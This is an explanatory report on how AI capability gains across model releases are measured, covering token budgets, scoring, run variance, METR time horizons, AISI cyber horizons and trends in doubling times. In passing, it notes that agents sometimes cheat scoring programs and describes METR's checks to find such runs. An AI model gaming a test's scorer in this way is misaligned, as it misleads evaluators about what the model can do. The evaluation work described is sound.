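# Measuring capability gains across frontier model releases, and the effect of test-time compute

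## How an AI agent is tested and what its compute budget limits

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors release new ones every few months, and researchers, customers and governments want to know how much each release adds. They can measure this by giving the old and new models the same tasks. For years those tasks were mostly exam questions, but the best models now get most such questions right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that evaluators have therefore moved to harder, longer tasks that require planning and tools, such as repairing a program.

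A model's score on a long task depends on how much test-time compute it uses, which is the computation it does while working on the task. Evaluators usually count this in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and they have to set a limit, or budget. Anyone comparing releases therefore needs to know how much better each new release does on the same tasks and how much of a score depends on the budget. The two answers are connected, and the easiest way to see why is to follow a single test from beginning to end.

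### One run, from the instruction to the check

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that it keeps no memory between calls and cannot act by itself. An agent is a model plus a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and passes results back to it. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops.

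In a hypothetical run, a small calendar program has a fault that makes events repeating monthly on the 31st disappear in every shorter month. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault, a request to fix it and a list of tools. The model first replies with a line or two of reasoning (the code probably moves to the next month without checking the day) and a command to search the program's files for the word "monthly". The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it on an isolated computer and adds the output to the conversation. The scaffold then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the next command.

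Each such round is called a turn. The agent finds the faulty function at turn 24 and writes a repair at turn 31. It then runs the program's own tests three times, fixing a new failure after each of the first two. At turn 40 it calls a tool named "submit", which ends the run. The evaluator's scoring program then runs a set of unit tests the agent has never seen, each a short program that checks one piece of behaviour. They all pass, so the run counts as a success.

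This cycle of reasoning, action and result is the ReAct loop, named after a paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), *ReAct*. At step *t* the model uses the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) to pick its next action, where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* is an action. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are text that changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but joins the context and can guide later steps. The paper capped runs at seven steps on a question-answering test and five on a fact-checking test because more steps did not help the model it used. These runs were very short by present standards.

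The loop is still standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, part of the guide to its evaluation software, Inspect, recommends the loop as the baseline for judging more complicated agents. In Inspect's version, if the model stops calling tools without submitting anything, the scaffold sends it a message asking it to continue or submit. By default, the agent gets one submission.

Forty turns is a realistic length for an agent run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults whose fixes are checked with unit tests. Their totals imply an average of about 31 tool calls per run.

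### Tokens, the context window and compaction

A token is a word or a fragment of one. In each call, the model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Reasoning tokens are the output tokens a model uses to work through a problem before it gives an answer or issues a command, and the major providers bill them as output.

An agent's total input tokens grow faster than its number of turns, because the model retains nothing between calls and the scaffold resends the entire conversation at every turn. Suppose the instruction and tool list in the calendar task take up 3,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000 more: 500 that the model generates and 1,500 that the tool returns. The input at turn *n* is then 3,000 + 2,000(*n* − 1) tokens, and the total input over *N* turns is 1,000*N*² + 2,000*N*. For the 40 turns of the calendar run, that is 1.68 million input tokens, compared with 20,000 output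 tokens. A run of 80 turns would use nearly four times as many tokens in total.

Real runs behave in much the same way. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert turn limits into tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software faults. A limit of 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million, so token use rose about 34-fold when the turn limit rose fivefold.

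The conversation must also fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives 200,000 tokens as the usual size for Claude models of early 2026. Anthropic has since listed windows of up to a million tokens, depending on the model. The calendar run needs about 81,500 tokens at its last turn, so it fits. If it had continued at the same rate, it would no longer have fitted into 200,000 tokens at turn 100. By default, Inspect ends a run when the conversation no longer fits.

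Context compaction avoids this. In its most common form, a model summarizes the older turns and the summary replaces them. Cruder methods delete old tool results or drop the oldest messages. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, Inspect's compaction starts by default when the input reaches 90% of the window, and it changes only the model's input, while the log keeps the full history. The agent can then keep working well beyond the limit of its window, but the summary may leave out a detail it needs later. Another reason to compact early is that the quality of a model's responses declines as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

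### How a limit can end a run too soon

Evaluators have good reasons to set limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* mentions agents that get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and commands that hang forever. A run that reaches a limit is still scored, "nearly always" as incorrect. But a limit can also stop an agent that is only a few turns from the answer.

The table applies six limits to the calendar run. Most of the settings come from the institute's guide, which gives them as examples rather than recommendations. We assume that each model call takes 12 seconds, each round of tests takes two and a half minutes, and the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

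| Limit | Setting | Where the calendar run stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of every kind | 500,000 | Turn 22, two turns before the agent finds the fault |
| Output tokens only | 500,000 | Nowhere: the run needs only 20,000 |
| Messages in the conversation | 30 | After turn 14 |
| Turns | 25 | After turn 25, with the fault found and no repair written |
| Clock time | 15 minutes | Turn 39, 18 seconds before the last tests finish |
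| Money | $2.00 | Turn 30, one turn before the repair |

Five of the six limits turn a success into a recorded failure, although the agent makes no mistake in any of these cases. The two token limits are set to the same number but give opposite results, because one counts the whole conversation again at every turn and the other ignores it. Under the clock-time limit, the correct repair is already in the file when time runs out, and it gets credit only if the scoring program inspects the files rather than accepting only submitted answers.

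Limits on clock time and money also depend on factors unrelated to an agent's ability. A busy provider slows every call, so Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most waiting. The calendar run costs $3.56 at the assumed prices and 18 cents with a model priced at a twentieth as much. A token limit restricts only what the agent writes, not the time it spends executing code. Wiedmann and colleagues limited their agents to 5, 10 or 20 minutes because executing code took up most of a run.

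Evaluators can also cap the reasoning in each call. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, separately from the budget for the whole run. The harm from a per-call cap is harder to notice, because the resulting failure looks like an ordinary wrong answer in the log. Suppose that tracing the calendar fault at turn 24 takes 3,000 reasoning tokens and the cap is 1,000. The model has to act on an incomplete analysis, may well change the wrong function, and submits at turn 26.

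How often agents run out of tokens before finding a correct answer varies a lot between tests. In one part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether each submission was right and let them try again. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 13.2% of runs used up a budget of 10 million tokens without a correct answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the budget was 30 million tokens, only 0.3% did. These figures don't show how many of the TerminalBench runs would have succeeded with a larger budget.

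### Scoring a run, and why one run is not enough

Most agentic tests use binary scoring, in which a run either succeeds or fails. If the calendar repair passes 11 of 12 hidden tests, it scores zero, whereas partial-credit scoring would give it 0.92. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, uses partial credit. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation, with points for good behaviour and penalties for bad. The score is the sum of points for the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive points. The scoring method affects how much a budget limit lowers scores, because a run that is cut short can keep some credit under partial scoring but usually gets none under binary scoring.

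Either kind of check can be faulty. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 15 tasks from its collection and changed the definitions of 40 others for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It generally did so because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or its scoring function had errors.

A larger problem is that the same agent behaves differently from run to run. A model picks each token partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different search, a different file and a different repair. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero did not make runs identical, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. They ran each combination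 of model, scaffold and temperature through all 500 tasks ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, so an announced gain of two or three points from a single pass could be luck.

Scores on a single task vary far more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task with partial credit. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. An evaluator who saw only the first run of each would rank Qwen far ahead, but the third runs reverse the order.

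Because an agent's results can vary between runs, evaluators repeat each task. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their configurations the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others, and concluded that about five runs are needed to compare configurations. METR uses six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page reporting each model's time horizon (the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%). Repeated runs also show how success is spread across tasks, which an average hides. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

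### Why the release and the budget cannot be judged apart

If a newer model solves the calendar task in 20 turns, it uses 450,000 tokens by the same arithmetic, compared with the older model's 1.7 million. With a budget of 500,000 tokens, only the newer model passes. With two million, both pass, and the score no longer shows the gain. But on a harder task that the newer model can solve with eight million tokens and the older one cannot solve at all, the score shows the gain only if the budget is at least eight million. A tight budget can therefore make a release look like a bigger or smaller advance than a generous one would, depending on the tasks.

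Experiments show the same dependence. Wiedmann and colleagues gave scientific tasks to agents built on three sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5. With more time, agents on the small and medium models finished more often, but the average quality of their finished work fell. With the large model, both completion rate and quality improved. The pattern largely held when they compared only configurations that finished under every time limit, so slow, poor runs entering the average don't fully explain it. The large model's advantage therefore depends on the time limit, and the effect of extra time depends on the model.

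Those models differed in size, but this report is concerned with successive releases. McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the oldest model from each company stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. The result is based on only twelve problems, so the details are uncertain, but it still supports their recommendation to compare releases under the same rules and token budget, and to repeat the comparison over a wide range of budgets. This produces a capability curve, a plot of score against the test-time compute allowed, instead of a single number.

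METR takes a more modest precaution. It first works on elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's best performance, using a small separate set of tasks. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. This check guards against the worst cases, but deciding what counts as large enough remains a judgement. Readers of other published scores often lack the information to make that judgement. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores, including papers, company reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget.

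## The time horizon: measuring capability by the length of the task

A percentage score depends on the tasks in the test. An agent that solves 60% of one set may solve 10% of another, so scores drop to a low level each time researchers move to harder tasks. This makes progress hard to track over several years. No ordinary test suits both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a model from 2025.

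In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, a scale that carries over from one set of tasks to the next. Richard Ngo had suggested the idea in 2023, and Kwa's team at METR turned it into a measurement. For each model, they estimated the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, and called this its 50% time horizon. GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds, while that of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, was about 110 minutes.

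### From success rates to a length of time

The method works because agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. They described the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

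*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, and *h* and *b* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *e* to the power *b*, or about 2.7 when *b* = 1.

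Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*:

*t*(*q*) = *h* × 2^(−ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/*b*)

At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. An agent with *h* = 120 minutes and *b* = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 120 × 2^(−1.386), or about 46 minutes. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of *b* and nothing else.)

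Two agents can share a 50% horizon and still differ a good deal in how dependable they are. Both agents below have a horizon of two hours:

| Human time for the task | Success rate with *b* = 1 | Success rate with *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 88% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 27% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 12% | 23% |
| **80% horizon** | **46 minutes** | **24 minutes** |

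The flatter curve better matches real agents. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. So a model that sometimes completes a two-hour task may be unreliable on tasks longer than half an hour.

A 99% horizon would be useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be highly sensitive to mistakes in the tests. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent fails 1% of the time.

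Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the horizon more generally in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without using the logistic curve. Their definition uses the model's average success rate on all tasks of a certain kind that take a human time *t*. The horizon at rate *q* is the value of *t* at which this average equals *q*. The logistic curve is then only one way of estimating the average. Each horizon applies to a particular kind of task, which for METR is software tasks, and a model has no single horizon for work in general.

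### How METR arrives at a number

The tasks come from three collections. Of the original 170 tasks, 66 were "software atomic actions" that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a varied set of tasks that take from 1 minute to 30 hours. One is to infer from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a Python script that does it, which takes a person 56 minutes. The last seven came from RE-Bench, which consists of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks from the same three sources.

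METR then needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a task time of two hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian report that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks.

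To test an agent, METR starts with elicitation on its small development set. It chooses a scaffold, such as a plain ReAct loop or a commercial coding tool like Claude Code, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to find runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

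The fit requires each run to be marked as a success or a failure, so partial-credit scores are converted using a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, an agent succeeds if its score at least matches the average for people who worked for seven to nine hours.

A program then searches for the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of close variants. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

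Kwa and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which shows how much the result might vary with other data. They drew task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fitted the curve again. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The ranges are wide. For GPT-5, METR estimated 214 minutes on the January 2026 suite, with an interval from 117 to 480.

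Much of that error is common to all models, though. If a suite includes four-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than any one model's horizon.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would take to do the task, though people often take them for the time an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. An agent that runs all night shows a long horizon only if it finishes something that would have taken a person that long.

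In a January reply to misreadings of its work, METR (2026) described the horizon as an amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

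An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can take over a day of somebody's job. METR's timings come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows it is much faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own software as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

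The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but agents improved at a similar rate on both messy and tidy tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with the horizons that the same models should have on METR's scale. The METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. They are estimates derived from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, but the gap is larger than the difference between contractors and maintainers can explain. It is good evidence against reading METR's hours as hours of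 ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence against using the horizon to compare models, which requires only that the same tasks and timings apply to all of them.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon on METR's first suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. On each of the others, it either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time.

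The same holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all model-task combinations, every run had the same result. That figure would be only about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people and each run were an independent draw. Much of what looks like chance therefore comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long, and a user can't tell from the horizon whether a particular task is one the model will usually complete or usually fail.

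### A cyber version with a higher threshold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to cyberattack skills. In its tasks, an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained target systems, for example by working out what a compiled program does or by breaking into a website. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the task lengths come from timing experts on just over a third of the tasks and from other experts' estimates for the rest.

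AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and stops every run at 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that, with that budget, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. This horizon would probably be longer with a larger budget, and would by definition be longer at a 50% threshold, so comparing it with METR's 50% horizon for the same model doesn't show that the model is worse at cyberattacks than at programming.

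The cap is deliberately low. AISI found that without it, the best models succeeded too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap also keeps the models comparable, but it understates what they can do and limits recent models the most.

### Where the suite runs out of tasks

Evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to locate it. If a model solves nearly every task, they can't observe where it starts to fail and have to extrapolate from the fitted curve. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every run under the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every run under the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted it.

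METR's January 2026 suite had more long tasks, but their lengths were mostly estimates. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. None was longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

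The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was already very uncertain. It was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. Although she works at METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. She still took the result as a sign that her forecasts had been too cautious.

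Near the ceiling, the assumed shape of the curve matters as much as the data. METR (2026) tested this in March by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few real failures there flatten the fit, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

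Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done so well on five of them, the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that most of these alternatives give results within the published intervals, and that the small number of tasks is a bigger problem than the statistics.

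The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but they are expensive to make and to time. A deeper problem, according to a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, is that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, so longer tasks that an agent can do alone in a sealed environment are less and less like real work. The commenter suggested training AI judges to estimate how long a task would take, or relying on observations of real work, though many of the resulting measures would not be in human hours.

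METR published its next set of measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the scale for work that a program can check, but how far that scale applies to other work remains unclear.

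### Whether human time measures difficulty

Even with plenty of tasks, the method relies on human time as a stand-in for difficulty. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that AI models can't solve some spatial reasoning and intuitive physics problems that people find easy, while they quickly finish other work that would take a person an extremely long time. He still thinks the clear trend in METR's results suggests that they measure something real.

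How well human completion time predicts AI success depends on the field. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between the two in video understanding, and that other researchers found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found it a strong predictor overall. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

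This is a serious objection to reading equal steps on METR's chart as equal gains, but it mostly affects models of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the standard one. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are wrong. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those METR has tried.

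The timings are also rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the timings, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. On the standard fit, this cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the best models.

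Leaving out failed human attempts, by contrast, probably makes the measured horizons too short. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest, but METR's average excludes that person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the frontier horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

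METR accepts much of this criticism, and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models". AISI defends human timings as more objective than the alternatives, but acknowledges that different experts might be faster or slower. The measure is easiest to defend when it is used to compare models, since an error that stretches every horizon by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort those ratios. ErnestScribbler suggests, though this can't be tested with the public data, that METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the gains of the newest models.

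## Comparing successive model releases on the same tasks

The ratio between two models' time horizons can show how much a new release adds, even if the individual estimates are wrong. This comparison requires both models to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, which evaluators find hard to maintain for long. Tasks become too easy and need replacing, companies withdraw old models, and evaluation software changes. Any of these can alter the measured rate of progress even when the models themselves haven't changed.

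### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same tasks, scoring, scaffold, token budget and number of runs for every model. Using the same tasks also makes the result more precise. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 60. If each had attempted its own random 100 tasks from a large pool, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) would be √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points, so the 10-point gain could easily be luck.

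If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the evaluator can ignore every task on which they had the same result. Suppose the new model solved 13 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 3 that the old one solved. If the models were equally good, each of these 16 differences would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. The ten-point gain is therefore fairly good evidence of a real improvement.

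The other conditions matter because a change in any of them can look like progress. If an evaluator repairs a scoring program between two releases, the newer model may get credit that the older one had no chance to earn. Extra runs make an average more precise, but they inflate a score that counts a task as solved when any run succeeds. AISI caps tokens in its cyber suite to hold the budget constant, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) generally uses ten runs per task.

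The *Trends Report* also compares success rates directly, without fitting a curve. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded 42% of the time. The improvement is obvious but hard to convert into a rate of progress. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon can keep rising as long as the suite has long enough tasks.

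### Eighteen months of growth

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. Over eighteen months, in which a leading company can release several models, the horizon grows 4.8-fold if the doubling time is 8 months, 14-fold if it is 4.7 months, and 32-fold if it is 3.6 months.

A task suite has to cover a wider range of lengths than the rise in horizon from the older model to the newer one. If an agent's success rate falls with task length at a typical rate (a slope of *b* = 0.6 in the logistic curve), it has an 80% chance of success on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks five times as long. To observe both the older model's successes and the newer model's failures, evaluators need tasks from a fifth of the older model's horizon to five times the newer model's.

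The table applies this to an older model with a one-hour horizon, which METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The shortest tasks should then take a person about 12 minutes. The doubling times are published estimates, rounded to a tenth of a month.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Rise in 18 months | Longest tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 4.8-fold | 24 hours |
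| METR, software, since 2019 | 6.4 months | 7-fold | 35 hours |
| METR, since 2023, first suite | 5.4 months | 10-fold | 50 hours |
| AISI, cyber, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14-fold | 71 hours |
| METR, since 2023, revised suite | 4.3 months | 18-fold | 90 hours |
| METR, since 2024, first suite | 3.6 months | 32-fold | 159 hours |
| METR, since 2024, revised suite | 2.9 months | 74-fold | 366 hours |

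According to METR's progress report, the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Even the revised suite, with tasks of up to about 30 hours, is long enough only for the slowest rate in the table. At the fastest rate, evaluators would need tasks that take a person about nine working weeks. They would also need to keep the short tasks, because otherwise the older model would fail everything and its horizon would have no clear lower limit.

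The window also has to be long enough for growth to exceed measurement error. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every two months. But as Cotra notes, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the gain could be anything from zero to twelvefold. Because both models attempted the same tasks, their estimates share some of this uncertainty. That makes it more likely that the gain was real, but its size remains very unclear.

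The same error distorts the estimated doubling time less over a longer period. Suppose the ratio between two horizons could be off by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. If the true rise over eighteen months is four doublings, the evaluator will measure between three and five and estimate a doubling time between 3.6 and 6 months. That range is narrow enough to distinguish rapid growth from slow growth, but not a doubling time of 4.7 months from one of 3.6. Testing more models within the period helps, but it doesn't correct errors that all of them share.

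### The trends so far

To estimate a doubling time, evaluators usually take only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. They plot the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *D*/*d*

Here *h* is the horizon, *D* is the release date in months from some starting point, *a* is a constant, and *d* is the doubling time. A straight line means exponential growth. If the later points lie above the line, growth has sped up.

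METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. After including models from late 2025, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. Growth since 2023 was faster, with a doubling time of 165 days on the original tasks and 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised task suite of January 2026.

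AISI's estimates for cyber tasks changed more abruptly. It estimated a doubling time of about eight months in November 2025, which the AISI *Trends Report* describes as an upper bound, and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't say whether this was an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend. The suite had no tasks hard enough to measure how far the two models exceeded the old trend.

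The fall from 8 months to 4.7 could reflect differences between the estimates rather than faster progress between November and February. The *Trends Report* describes cyber horizons from early 2023, when they were under ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they were over an hour. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. If growth was already faster after that point, leaving out the earlier years would by itself shorten the doubling time. The *Trends Report* also took its task lengths from experts' estimates, whereas AISI's later analysis used timed attempts for over a third of the tasks.

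As a check, AISI calculated the trend in METR's 80% horizons over nearly the same period, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview. The doubling time was 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included, so two organisations using different tasks found similar growth. The results aren't fully independent because both tested many of the same models and software engineering overlaps with cyber skills. But it would be surprising if faults in two separately built suites produced nearly the same trend.

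Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November 2026 update, which used longer tasks. It gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, which matches METR's figure for the period since 2023 rather than the original seven months. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the new judgement tasks. Kinniment and colleagues add in the update's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

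### New tasks, new trend

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shows how much a trend depends on the tasks, because METR published estimates from both the old and new suites. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so the total rose from 170 to 228 and only 102 tasks stayed the same. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed its evaluation software, but attributes only a small share of the difference between the two sets of estimates to that change.

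The post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which METR describes as progress 20% more rapid. Counted in doublings per year, the increase is slightly larger, from 2.2 to 2.8, or 26%. The line became steeper because the oldest models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose:

| Model | First suite | Revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
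| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

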